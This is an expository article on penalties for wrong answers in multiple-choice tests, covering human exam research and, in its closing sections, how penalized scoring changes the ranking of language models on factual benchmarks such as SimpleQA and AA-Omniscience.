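The case against formula scoring uses the same example. If the students can rule out one option on each of the 40 questions, a guess is worth 1/9 of a point on average. A student who guesses on all of them will therefore score about 4.4 points more on average than one with the same knowledge who leaves them blank, so the score partly measures willingness to guess. Under number-right scoring, both would answer every question and neither would have an advantage. Which method is better therefore depends on how often students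 leave blanks when they know something useful, and studies of real exams disagree about this.

Experiments comparing the two methods haven't settled the matter. Frary's guide describes the 1973 review by Diamond and Evans as a long list of seemingly contradictory results, many from studies with flawed methods. In a 1982 simulation of moderately difficult tests without time pressure, Frary found no discernible advantage for formula scoring in reliability or validity. The guide concludes that the benefits and harms in real exams are generally minimal. It suggests this is because few students are totally ignorant on many questions, and those who are may guess anyway. In either case, the penalty prevents few blind guesses.

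Small differences in these statistics can still matter in practice. Lord (1962), in *Formula Scoring and Validity*, calculated that dropping formula scoring usually lowers validity only slightly when measured as a correlation, but that the loss can look larger when expressed in terms of test length. Similarly, by the standard formula relating reliability to test length, raising reliability from 0.90 to 0.91 takes about 12% more questions. An examiner who could get the same improvement by changing the marking would save students some time, provided the change didn't disadvantage cautious students.

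Espinosa and Gardeazabal (2010), in *Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests*, favour a fairly high penalty. They simulated students who differed in risk aversion and answered only when it was in their interest. A penalty treats risk-averse students unfairly, but in the simulations this harm was small compared with the measurement error that the penalty prevented. The result held whether knowledge was all-or-nothing or partial, and when the exam had a pass mark. This is a good answer to the claim that any unfairness to cautious students rules out a penalty. It is weaker evidence about real exams, because the simulated students respond optimally given their attitude to risk, while real students may misunderstand the penalty or misjudge what they know.

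Direr, in *Efficient Scoring of Multiple-Choice tests*, sets the marks for blanks and errors separately and assumes that students dislike losses. The best scheme encourages the weakest students to leave blanks, except on very long tests. The best mark for a blank is positive on tests of limited length and negative on long ones. Direr also finds that students' dislike of losses generally makes scores more accurate because it leads them to leave more blanks. Students' caution is usually seen as a problem, and an exam that is more accurate overall can still be unfair to some students.

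In a more recent review, *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, Kanzow and Schmidt (2023) found 21 marking schemes in 258 sources. For each scheme, they calculated the expected score of a student who knows half the answers and guesses the rest. On five-option questions, this student's expected score ranged from −60% under the harshest scheme to 92% under the most lenient. Number-right scoring gives 60%, and formula scoring gives 50%, which is the share of answers the student knows.

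The −60% score comes from a scheme that deducts 3 points per error, which implies a confidence threshold of 75%. The calculation assumes that students answer every question, but at that penalty they should leave a question blank if they have only a 20% chance of being right. A student who left the unknown half blank would score 50%. The review concludes that a pass mark only makes sense together with the scoring method and, usually, the number of options. An examiner who wants students to know half the material could use number-right scoring and set the pass mark at 60% instead of 50%. This corrects for the average gain from guessing, but not for how lucky each student is.

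On the present evidence, neither formula scoring nor number-right scoring is clearly better for exams in general. The College Board described both methods as valid when it announced that it was dropping the AP deduction, in a notice reposted in Diamond Bar High School's *Changes In Advanced Placement Exams Announced*. Frary recommends considering formula scoring only where many students would otherwise guess blindly on many questions. Examples are very difficult qualifying exams with a low pass mark and speed tests, where students scored only on right answers should guess at random on the questions they didn't reach. For ordinary classroom tests, Frary prefers number-right scoring, since students who have been taught the material should seldom be totally ignorant. Deciding when to guess under formula scoring can also slow some students down and keep them from finishing.

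### Certainty-based marking

With a single penalty, an examiner can learn only whether a student's confidence is above or below one threshold. A student who is 26% sure and one who is 99% sure both answer, and both get the same mark if they are right. Certainty-based marking asks students to say how sure they are of their answers. The physiologist Tony Gardner-Medwin introduced the best-known version at University College London (UCL) in 1994, initially to improve students' study habits. *Confidence-Based Marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) describes a scale with three levels of certainty.

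| Certainty | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Average mark at confidence p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1 | 0 | p |
| Level 2 | 2 | −2 | 4p − 2 |
| Level 3 | 3 | −6 | 9p − 6 |

A blank and a wrong answer at level 1 both score 0, so answering at level 1 is never worse than leaving a blank. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, level 2 has a higher expected score than level 1 when 4p − 2 > p, which means p > 2/3. Level 3 has a higher expected score than level 2 when 9p − 6 > 4p − 2, which means p > 0.8.

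These switching points are ordinary confidence thresholds. Moving from level 1 to level 2 adds 1 mark if the answer is right and takes away 2 if it is wrong, so it is a bet with a penalty of 2 and a threshold of two thirds. Moving from level 2 to level 3 adds another mark if the answer is right and takes away another 4 if it is wrong, which gives a penalty of 4 and a threshold of 80%. Level 1 itself has no penalty, so each question offers the student three bets, with penalties of 0, 2 and 4.

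A student who is 75% sure does best at level 2, averaging 1 mark, compared with 0.75 at either of the other levels. Students never gain on average by overstating or understating their confidence. Gardner-Medwin calls a scheme with this property a "proper marking scheme" in *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science*.

#### Designing the marks

The step-by-step calculation also quickly shows whether a new scheme works. The thresholds have to rise from each level to the next, or some levels will never be worth choosing. Gardner-Medwin criticises a simpler-looking scheme that gives 1, 2 or 3 marks for a right answer and deducts 1, 2 or 3 for a wrong one. Each step up adds 1 mark if the answer is right and deducts 1 more if it is wrong, so every threshold is 50%. Anyone more than 50% sure should always choose level 3, and anyone less sure should leave a blank. Students who honestly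 reported middling certainty would score lower on average than those who had worked this out.

A more elaborate scheme, which Hassmén and Hunt published in 1994, has five confidence levels. It gives 20, 54, 74, 94 or 100 marks for a right answer and 10, −8, −32, −64 or −120 for a wrong one. The level with the highest expected mark changes at confidences of about 35%, 55%, 62% and 90%. These thresholds rise as they should, but few students could work them out from the marks. Gardner-Medwin argues that a scheme students can't remember does little more than encourage them to think about their confidence in a general way.

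The UCL marks suit true/false questions, where confidence in the preferred answer can't be below 50%. For questions with more options, Gardner-Medwin also tried lower penalties of 0, 1 and 4, which put the thresholds at 50% and 75%. In over 10,000 practice answers, relatively inexperienced users seemed to choose levels that fitted the original thresholds better. The widely used teaching platform Moodle offers the original marks, with thresholds of 67% and 80%, according to its guide *Using certainty-based marking*.

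#### Results at University College London

UCL began using the scheme in parts of its medical exams in 2001. *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) compared it with number-right scoring in 17 exams, each with 250 to 300 true/false questions and more than 300 students. Reliability, measured by Cronbach's alpha, was 92.4% with certainty-based marking and 88.7% with number-right scoring. Number-right scoring would need about 55% more questions to reach the same reliability, according to the formula relating reliability to test length.

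More reliable marks aren't necessarily a better measure of knowledge, since they might consistently measure something else, such as how well students judge their own certainty. Gardner-Medwin therefore split each exam into odd and even questions and tested which score on one half better predicted the number of right answers on the other. Certainty marks did slightly better than the number of right answers, with an average correlation of 0.829 against 0.814. Among the bottom third of students, where decisions about passing and failing matter most, the correlations were 0.460 against 0.428.

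For most students, the share of right answers at each level fell within the range for which that level was the best choice. The students had practised with the scheme and received detailed feedback. The analysis raised the marks of those whose confidence was too high or too low, by 1.2% on average, so that nobody could fail through poor calibration alone. This adjustment exceeded 2% for underconfidence on 18% of papers and for overconfidence on about 3%. The reliability figures therefore come from practised students with partly corrected marks, and a first attempt elsewhere might go less well. *Certainty-Based Marking on Multiple-Choice Items* (Wu, Vanerum and colleagues, 2021), a study of 334 physiotherapy students that used a different set of marks, found that attitudes to risk distorted the certainty students reported.

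Certainty marks can also look discouragingly low. A student who gets 80% of answers right typically receives only 50% of the maximum, according to Gardner-Medwin's *Optimisation of certainty-based assessment scores* (2013). This is a good result, because choosing level 2 or level 3 for every answer would have given an average of 1.2 marks out of 3, or 40%. The student gained the extra 10 percentage points by telling reliable answers apart from doubtful ones.

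To make the results easier to read, Gardner-Medwin proposed reporting the ordinary percentage of right answers plus or minus a small bonus for this skill. The bonus is about a tenth of the difference between the student's average certainty mark and the average they would have received by using one suitable level throughout. For the student above, that is 0.1 × (1.5 − 1.2), or 3 percentage points. In the 17 UCL exams, adding the bonus raised the correlation between the two halves of an exam from 0.80 to 0.86, which Gardner-Medwin equates to adding 57% more questions. The power to predict ordinary accuracy rose by only 16%. Much of the gain in reliability therefore seems to come from measuring how well students judge their own answers. That is useful in an exam for future doctors, who will have to decide when to look something up, but less relevant if the examiner only wants to know how many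 facts students have learned.

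## How examinees respond to penalties

A student who wants as many points as possible should answer whenever the chance of being right is above the threshold, but many students leave questions blank anyway. In *To Guess or Not to Guess*, Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993) used decision theory to examine formula scoring and argued against it. Under the usual deduction, a guess is worth at least as much on average as a blank, so a student who cares only about the expected score never has a reason to leave a question blank.

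The deduction for wrong answers prevents guessing mainly among students who dislike risk, misjudge their chances or obey instructions not to guess, while those who have worked out the scoring rule can answer everything. Budescu and Bar-Hillel conclude that good instructions are very hard to write for such a mixed group. They argue that even advising students to answer when they have partial knowledge is problematic, though it generally helps. They prefer number-right scoring because it discourages blanks and depends less on students' motives or their ability to judge the odds.

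Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali (2005), in *Scoring and keying multiple choice tests*, go further and call penalizing errors "irrational". That seems too strong. A student who has no idea of the answer and dislikes risk even very slightly will prefer to leave a blank, and this is the case in which Lord thought a penalty could help. The argument that answering is never worse also applies only to low penalties. With c = 4, a student who is 60% sure loses a full point on average by answering, so a student who wants the highest expected score should leave the question blank.

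Budescu and Bo (2015), in *Analyzing Test-Taking Behavior*, modelled students who know the scoring rule but feel losses more keenly than gains. In their model, any penalty lowers students' scores more than it should, especially for those who most dislike risk and losses, and scores become less accurate as the penalty rises. Espinosa and Gardeazabal concluded nearly the opposite from simulated students who answered whenever it was in their interest. Which model is the better guide depends on how real students behave.

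### How loss aversion moves the threshold

Budescu and Bo took their description of students from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. According to this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point instead of by their final total. They tend to be loss-averse, meaning a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size.

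Suppose losses weigh λ times as much as gains. A student will then answer only if p is greater than λ(1 − p)c, which gives

p > λc/(1 + λc).

For an examinee who weighs losses λ times as heavily as gains, the confidence threshold for answering is the ordinary one with λc in place of the penalty c. If λ is 2, a penalty of 1/4 has the effect of a penalty of 1/2, and the threshold rises from 1/5 to 1/3.

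| Penalty c | Threshold for the highest expected score | Effective penalty if losses weigh double | Threshold the student acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 20% | 1/2 | 33% |
| 1/3 | 25% | 2/3 | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 80% | 8 | 89% |

On a five-option question with a penalty of 1/4, this student will leave a blank after ruling out one option and will be undecided after ruling out two. Each blank loses a small fraction of a point on average, but over 20 such questions the loss adds up to between 1.25 and 3.3 points, which can matter near a pass mark or when competing for university places.

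Loss aversion also implies that how a marking scheme is described can change behavior even if the incentive stays the same. An examiner could tell students that they start with full marks and lose nothing for a correct answer, 1 point for a blank and 1.25 for an error. The final scores are the same as with a penalty of 1/4. But blanks and errors are now both losses, so doubling the weight of losses doubles both the expected loss from answering and the loss from leaving a blank, and the threshold returns to 20%. The same happens if every outcome is a gain, as on the scale that gives credit for abstaining.

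According to prospect theory, people are cautious when choosing between gains but take risks to avoid losses. If so, students should answer most readily when the examiner describes every outcome as a loss, and they may even answer when their confidence is below the threshold.

### Framing experiments

Bereby-Meyer, Meyer and Flascher (2002), in *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests*, asked people to imagine taking tests and say how certain they would need to be before answering a question. Participants were more willing to guess when the scoring rule drew attention to possible losses. They were also more willing when they expected a low grade, which the researchers interpret as already facing a loss. A final experiment with a more realistic task gave the same results.

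The effect of low grades has another possible explanation. If an exam has a pass mark, a student who is about to fail by two points has nothing to lose by guessing, because failing by five points is no worse. Extra guessing can then be sensible even when it lowers the expected score, since it may raise the chance of passing.

In *Decision making under internal uncertainty*, Bereby-Meyer, Meyer and Budescu (2003) gave participants a general-knowledge test with 34 solvable questions and 6 unsolvable ones. One scoring rule used only gains and the other only losses. Under both, the best strategy for maximizing the score was to answer every question. Participants answered more readily under the rule with losses, as prospect theory predicts.

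Researchers made a similar comparison in real exams at the University of the Balearic Islands in Spain during the 2018–19 academic year. The exams counted for 20% to 33% of the course grade. The researchers assigned 537 students, mostly at random, to one of two descriptions of the scoring. Some students read that they would earn 5 points out of 100 for each correct answer and lose 1.25 for each error. The others read that they would start with 100 points and lose 6.25 for each error and 5 for each blank. The same answers receive the same total under both descriptions.

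Students who started with full marks left an average of 2.60 questions blank, 18% fewer than the other group's 3.19, but their scores did not improve. On questions that nearly everyone answered, they did about 3 to 5 percentage points worse than the other students. The unfamiliar description may have made them anxious, but the experiment didn't test this. An examiner who reduces blanks in this way may also make the answers worse.

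Describing the scheme as a set of gains doesn't seem to help much either. In 2013, Espinosa and Gardeazabal reported a field experiment that replaced an ordinary penalty with an equivalent scheme that never took points away. The overall number of blanks didn't change noticeably. Credit for abstaining may therefore not remove people's reluctance to answer, although one experiment can't rule out a small effect.

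Studies also disagree about whether students leave blanks because they dislike losses or because they dislike uncertainty. Karle, Engelmann and Peitz (2022) matched students' exam answers with their choices in classroom experiments that measured both attitudes. More loss-averse students left more blanks, but more risk-averse students did not. Among the 166 students in the Balearic experiment who also completed a paid survey, the new description reduced blanks more for those who were risk-averse, and loss aversion made no detectable difference. This second sample was small and its members volunteered, so it is weak evidence against the first result, but the question remains open.

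Risk aversion has trouble explaining why students who care about their total score would leave many blanks on a long exam, because good and bad luck on separate questions tend to cancel out. *Shut Up And Guess*, a forum post about students who refused to guess, gives an example. On a true/false test with a penalty of 1/2, a blind guess gains a quarter of a point on average. A student who guesses on 30 questions gains 7.5 points on average and has only about a 2% chance of losing points overall. Someone who leaves those questions blank probably dislikes the thought of losing half a point on each question more than the uncertainty in the total.

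### Gender gaps in blanks and scores

If some groups of students leave more blanks than others with the same knowledge, a penalty will lower their scores relative to the others. Most research on this compares men and women.

Baldiga (2014), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, ran an experiment in the Boston area with 406 men and women. They answered practice questions from the SAT II history tests, some with a penalty for wrong answers and some without. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty. With a penalty, women answered significantly fewer questions than men, although the two groups didn't differ in knowledge or confidence. Differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half the gap. People who skipped questions scored significantly lower than others with the same knowledge.

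The experiment rules out the simplest explanation, that the women knew less or thought they knew less. It leaves more than half of the gap between men and women unexplained. Baldiga also made it more obvious that the test was an evaluation, but this didn't affect the gap.

Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2021), in *Brave boys and play it safe girls*, analysed about 10,000 multiple-choice maths tests. On half the questions, a blank earned some credit. On the other half, it scored the same as a wrong answer, so there was no reason to leave one. Girls still left more blanks than boys on these questions, by 0.17 standard deviations. Credit for blanks increased the difference by another 0.14 standard deviations. The gap in scores grew by only 0.05 standard deviations, but that moved girls down about 10 more places in the ranking.

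The blanks on questions without credit are hard to explain by risk alone, because an answer could not score less than a blank. Some students may have run out of time or misunderstood the instructions, and others may dislike giving an answer they can't justify. In Baldiga's experiment, by contrast, removing the penalty eliminated blanks, so people's behaviour in one test may not carry over to another.

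#### Chile and Turkey

Evidence on a much larger scale comes from Chile, which removed the deduction for wrong answers from its national university entrance exam. Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, found that women skipped many more questions than men before the change. The reform reduced this difference and narrowed the gender gap in scores, mainly among high performers and in maths, social science and chemistry.

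Comparing exams before and after a reform can mix the reform's effects with those of other changes. But an accident in an earlier Chilean exam also suggests that the stated penalty matters. At one test site, 439 candidates received the wrong instructions for the language exam and believed that wrong answers would not lose them points. They left significantly fewer blanks than officials expected based on the site's past results and on two classrooms there that had received the correct instructions. The council of university rectors (CRUCH), which reported the case in *Liceo de San Bernardo*, decided to mark their exams without deductions.

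The officials said this put the 439 candidates on an equal footing with everyone else. It followed the instructions they had received, but such scores are hard to make exactly comparable. Candidates who had guessed freely kept the points from lucky guesses and lost nothing for unlucky ones. Applying the penalty afterwards would also have been unfair, because they might have left some of those questions blank if they had known about it.

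On the Turkish university entrance exam, the gender gap in skipped questions depends on the subject. Saygin and Atwater (2021), in *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests*, used official records for candidates in several academic tracks. Women skipped significantly more questions than men only in the quantitative track. Within that track, the gap was larger in maths and on harder questions, but in literature men skipped more. Students' assessments of their own ability helped explain the pattern.

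The reversal between maths and literature suggests that students' willingness to answer also depends on how good they think they are at the subject. If women were only more averse to risk in general, we would expect a similar difference in both subjects. Akyol, Key and Krishna, who also studied the Turkish exam, concluded that differences in risk aversion do not explain the overall difference between men's and women's scores.

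#### Studies that found no harm

Funk and Perrone (2016), in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, found no evidence that penalties hurt women relative to men. They gave more than 500 microeconomics students at a Spanish university a final exam with penalties in one part and none in the other, and randomly varied which questions carried penalties. Women did better than men on both parts, and their advantage was larger on the part with penalties. Risk aversion affected which questions students answered but didn't affect their overall scores.

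These findings conflict less than they appear to, because a difference in blanks can be real and still have little effect on scores. Cautious students first skip the questions they are least sure of. For example, with five-option questions and a penalty of 1/4 point, leaving five extra blanks lowers a student's score by about 0.3 points on average if the student could have ruled out one option on each, but by almost 1.9 points if the student could have ruled out three. The effect on scores therefore depends on both the number of blanks and what the students knew about the questions they skipped.

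How students respond to penalties also depends on whether they can express partial knowledge. In elimination testing, they cross out the options they think are wrong and can earn credit without choosing a single answer. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* compared this with ordinary negative marking. Under elimination testing, the average share of blanks fell by 5.3% and fewer students left any blanks, though average grades did not rise.

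Other studies suggest that such formats may affect gender gaps. *Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias* describes a form of negative marking that, as its title indicates, did not put either sex at a disadvantage. Petrova (2026), in *Women score higher than men on fluid intelligence tests*, reports on a more recent experiment published in the *Journal of Political Economy*. Participants could earn money and spread their answers across several options according to how sure they were, and women outscored men. Both formats involve more than a choice between one answer and a blank, so these results don't show what would happen if an examiner only changed the size of an ordinary penalty.

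### What happened when Dutch medical schools dropped "don't know"

Differences in caution also affect comparisons between individual students. Dutch medical students take a progress test four times a year throughout their six-year degree. The test used to have 200 questions, a penalty for wrong answers and a question mark option worth 0 points. The medical schools then replaced it with a computerised version that adjusts its difficulty to each student and has no question mark option. *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* (van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues, 2025) followed 5,914 students who had taken both versions.

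The two tests ranked students fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.74. But among students with the same score on the old test, those who had chosen the question mark more often generally did better on the new one. In the first-year group, students who chose the question mark one standard deviation more often scored 0.47 standard deviations higher on the new test. The difference fell steadily to 0.22 in the fifth-year group.

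One would expect this if cautious students had been hiding some of their knowledge. Suppose two students get the same score under formula scoring, but one leaves many questions blank despite being able to rule out some options. That student probably knows more than the score suggests and would do better than the other on a test that requires an answer to every question. The smaller effect among older students could mean that they had learned to use the question mark better.

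The researchers also divided students into clusters with similar scores and habits. In the fifth-year clusters, the relationship mostly reversed, and heavier users of the question mark did worse on the new test. The researchers suggest that some older students had used the option strategically to improve their old scores. That's possible, but they formed the clusters partly from scores on the new test, the outcome they were trying to explain. Such grouping can distort or even reverse the relationship, so the result for each whole year is more convincing.

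Even that result doesn't show why students left blanks. The researchers had no measurements of risk aversion or confidence, and the tests differed in other ways. For example, students could move freely between questions on the old test but had to answer them in order on the new one. The result is still good evidence that scores on the old test reflected both knowledge and the habit of leaving blanks.

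### Confidence, attitude to risk and misread instructions

Students can leave a question blank for several reasons, which call for different remedies. Suppose three students leave the same five-option question blank when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1/4 point. Each had correctly ruled out two options, so each had a one in three chance of guessing right and would have gained a sixth of a point on average by answering.

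Anna doesn't trust her reasons for ruling out the two options and thinks she would be guessing blindly. Her confidence is too low. She needs practice questions with feedback on how often she is right when she feels unsure. Students at University College London got this kind of practice through certainty-based marking.

Ben knows he has a one in three chance of being right, but he hates losing marks. If losing a mark matters three times as much to him as gaining one, he needs to be 43% sure before he will answer. Better feedback on his accuracy won't help, because he already knows his chances. The examiner could describe the marks differently or remove the penalty, though the Balearic experiment suggests that changing the description can have side effects.

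Carla thinks an error loses a whole point, which would make the threshold 50%. With that penalty, leaving a blank would be right. She needs clearer instructions, preferably with an example of a question worth answering.

These causes can also combine, and some students aren't trying to get the highest expected score. One student in *Shut Up And Guess* objected to guessing on moral grounds but later guessed freely on an exam without a penalty. A student who already has enough points to pass may have good reason to stop, because more guesses could bring the total below the pass mark. A researcher who sees only the completed exam can't tell which explanation applies to which student. Researchers could distinguish some of the explanations by asking students how confident they are before they decide whether to answer, and by checking that they understand the penalty.

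Misjudged confidence and misread instructions can lead any test-taker, human or not, to the wrong decision.

A penalty can't change a ranking when everyone answers every question. Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods*, confirmed that it doesn't change who passes either, if the pass marks require the same level of knowledge. They simulated exams with no skipped questions under number-right scoring and under penalties of 1/4 and 1, and exactly the same students passed each time.

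The findings about loss aversion, anxiety and gender do not follow from the scoring rule. They come from observations of people, often students at a particular university or candidates in one country. A computer program that only compares its confidence p with the threshold t will behave the same way whether the examiner calls the difference in marks a gain or a loss. A language model might imitate human reactions in its training data, but that needs a separate test.

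### Why examiners drop or keep penalties

When the College Board announced in 2014 that the redesigned SAT would drop the wrong-answer penalty, it said that simpler, more transparent scoring would encourage students to give their best answer to every problem. This reasoning had little to do with loss aversion. The aim was reasonable for an exam whose old penalty already made every informed guess worthwhile. Students no longer had to work out when guessing was in their interest, and nobody could lose points by being too cautious to guess.

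Pink and colleagues mention other objections to penalties. Students may find the penalties unfair or discouraging, and in some countries the law restricts negative marks on individual questions. The scores may also reflect willingness to take risks or skill at taking tests. These objections are strongest when an exam is meant to measure only knowledge and when small differences decide who gets a place.

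Some medical schools in the Netherlands, Germany, Canada and the United Kingdom have used penalties in progress tests. All students take a test at the level expected of graduates, so beginners will have no idea about many of the answers. Penalties and a "don't know" option are meant to reduce guessing and encourage students to think about how sure they are.

Such an option is less necessary in a test that adjusts to each student's level, because beginners can be given fewer questions that are far too hard for them. That makes the Dutch schools' decision to remove the question mark easier to defend than it would be for a fixed test. Van Wijk and colleagues recommend dropping formula scoring if the aim is to follow students' knowledge over time. They suggest that formula scoring or certainty-based marking may be more suitable if a school also wants future doctors to practise judging their own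 certainty, with training for students too cautious to use it well.

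## Grading language models with a penalty

Most people who test language models report accuracy, the share of all questions that the model gets right. They deduct nothing for a wrong answer, so the penalty is c = 0.

### Why guessing wins at c = 0

Kalai and colleagues prove in a few lines that guessing beats abstaining. Suppose a model can give any of a finite number of responses to a question, including some abstentions. The grader gives each response 1 or 0, with at least one response getting 1 and every abstention getting 0. The model doesn't know which response is right, but it assigns each a probability of being right.

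At least one response must be right, so these probabilities add up to 1 or more. Since there are finitely many responses, at least one of them has a probability above 0. Its expected score equals that probability, and abstaining scores 0, so abstaining is never the best response, even if that probability is small.

The advantage of guessing can be tiny. In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that has no information about someone's birthday and guesses September 10, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses would get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong. An accuracy leaderboard would rank it above an otherwise identical model that answered "I don't know". Any penalty above 1/364 of a point per wrong answer would reverse that order.

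The proof assumes that abstaining never counts as correct, but some tests include questions with too little information to answer, where the right response is to say so. The proof also describes what a model should do to maximize its score, which may differ from what models actually do. Kalai and colleagues connect the two by noting that developers choose training data and methods partly by their effect on benchmark scores.

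### Ten popular benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues looked at four influential leaderboards, as they stood in mid-2025, to see how common right-or-wrong grading is. Two, Stanford's HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing tests. The other two are SWE-bench, in which models try to fix real software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The four leaderboards together use ten different tests.

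Nine of the ten benchmarks give essentially no credit for "I don't know". MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice exams without an option to abstain. Three others test mathematics or multistep reasoning and count only correct answers. SWE-bench scores a faulty repair the same as an admission that the model couldn't find a fix.

The exception is WildBench, in which other language models grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, admitting ignorance may score lower than guessing. A reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a "fair" reply with factual errors or hallucinations can get 5 or 6.

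Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, based on the model's stated confidence in each answer. This is useful, but it doesn't replace a penalty for wrong answers. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% stated confidence has a perfect calibration error of zero. A model that is always right but has 0% stated confidence gets the worst possible calibration error.

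The review covers prominent tests, not a random sample, and HELM as a whole includes some tests that accept "I don't know". But the prominent tests are the ones whose results developers advertise. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave results for several of them. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks instead of adding more hallucination tests, which developers could ignore.

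It is harder to say how much these incentives have shaped models. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than the older o4-mini on a well-known factual test, so developers don't always put accuracy first.

### Two models on SimpleQA

That test was SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues ran both models on it with a closed rubric, meaning the models weren't told how the grader would treat errors and abstentions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%.

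| Penalty c | Threshold t | o4-mini, points per 100 questions | GPT-5-mini, points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| 1 | 50% | −56.2 | −4.8 |
| 3 | 75% | −209.8 | −46.4 |

With no penalty, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini because it got 4.6 more answers right per 100 questions. It also got 56 more wrong, so the two models tie when the penalty is 4.6/56, or about 0.08, and GPT-5-mini scores higher at any larger penalty. A penalty of 0.08 implies a confidence threshold of 7.6%, so o4-mini is the better choice only for someone who wants a model to answer even when the answer is more than 90% likely to be wrong.

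At c = 1, however, both models score worse than a model that answers nothing. GPT-5-mini was right on 43% of the questions it answered and o4-mini on 21%, both below the 50% threshold. GPT-5-mini beats always abstaining only when the penalty is below 0.77.

The figures vary between runs. Kalai and colleagues' summary quotes earlier results from OpenAI, in which o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and the newer model, listed there as gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The newer model's accuracy differs by 6 percentage points between the two sets of results, more than the gap between the two models in either set, so the accuracy ranking is less certain than it looks. The difference in errors is far larger, and with OpenAI's figures the newer model overtakes o4-mini at an even lower penalty, about 0.04.

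### Leaderboards that penalize errors

The 2024 paper that introduced SimpleQA already discussed a score that deducts points for wrong answers. Developers still often report plain accuracy on the test, which Kalai and colleagues say goes against its creators' intentions.

Some evaluators now publish a penalized score. Anthropic's "net score" is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so c = 1 and the threshold is 50%. Kalai and colleagues consider this threshold arguably better than zero, but not suitable for every use.

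Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives Mythos 5.1 a net score of 0.57 on the public questions from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The model had no web access during the test. It scored slightly lower than the earlier Mythos 5, though the difference was within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

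The extra right and wrong answers nearly cancelled out at c = 1, so the choice between these two models depends on the penalty. Mythos 5.1 scores higher on accuracy alone, but Mythos 5 would score higher at c = 3.

#### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models. The benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a score of 0 means the model gave as many right answers as wrong ones, so again c = 1. The best model at the time scored 4.8, and only three models scored above 0.

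When the test came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, but that Anthropic's models led on the penalized score because they made fewer errors. In results from the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, with 68% of questions right, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54 against Claude's 46.

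Artificial Analysis dropped questions that were too easy for current models, and most models score lower on the new version. The rise in the top score from 4.8 to 54 therefore probably understates how much models have improved.

The page also gives a hallucination rate, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's is 11%. This rate and its net score imply that it got about 59% of questions right and 4.6% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 must have got about 22% wrong. These shares give approximate scores at other penalties, if partial answers count as abstentions.

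| Penalty c | Threshold t | Gemini 4 Carbon, points per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1, points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 50% | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 75% | 45 | 2 |
| 9 | 90% | 18 | −130 |

The ranking flips at a penalty of about 0.54, or a threshold of 35%. At c = 1 the two models look fairly close, but for a user who needs 90% confidence, Gemini 4 Carbon is useful and Claude Fable 5.1 is much worse than no answers. This assumes that each model would still answer the same questions if told the penalty, but Fable might well abstain more often if the penalty were high.

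#### Problems with the hallucination rate

A low hallucination rate doesn't mean much by itself, because a model can get one by rarely answering, and a model that never answered would have a rate of 0%. In another set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

Combining the hallucination rate with accuracy can also create odd incentives. According to its methodology, Artificial Analysis uses these two measures in its overall Intelligence Index instead of the net score. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10%, and 100% minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%.

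Suppose a model gets 68 of 100 questions right and 22 wrong, and abstains on 10, which is roughly Fable 5.1's record. Its hallucination rate is 22/32, or 69%. If it answers one more question correctly instead of abstaining, its accuracy rises to 69%, but its hallucination rate also rises, to 22/31, or 71%. The combined contribution of the two measures to the index falls slightly, from 8.36 points to 8.35, so this model would gain nothing by answering even a question it was certain about.

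A model with 40 right answers, 30 wrong ones and 30 abstentions would gain by answering if it was more than about 59% sure. The index therefore sets a different threshold for each model, depending on its other answers. A fixed deduction for each wrong answer avoids this problem.

### Setting up a penalized test

Anyone grading a model with a penalty has to choose c, decide what counts as abstaining, check that the grader is reliable, and report the results in a way that suits readers with different needs.

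#### Choosing the penalty

If a test is for a particular use, the penalty should reflect how much harm a wrong answer does in that use compared with no answer. A general benchmark has no single set of users, so c = 1 is a convenient default, but it rewards answers that are barely more likely to be right than wrong.

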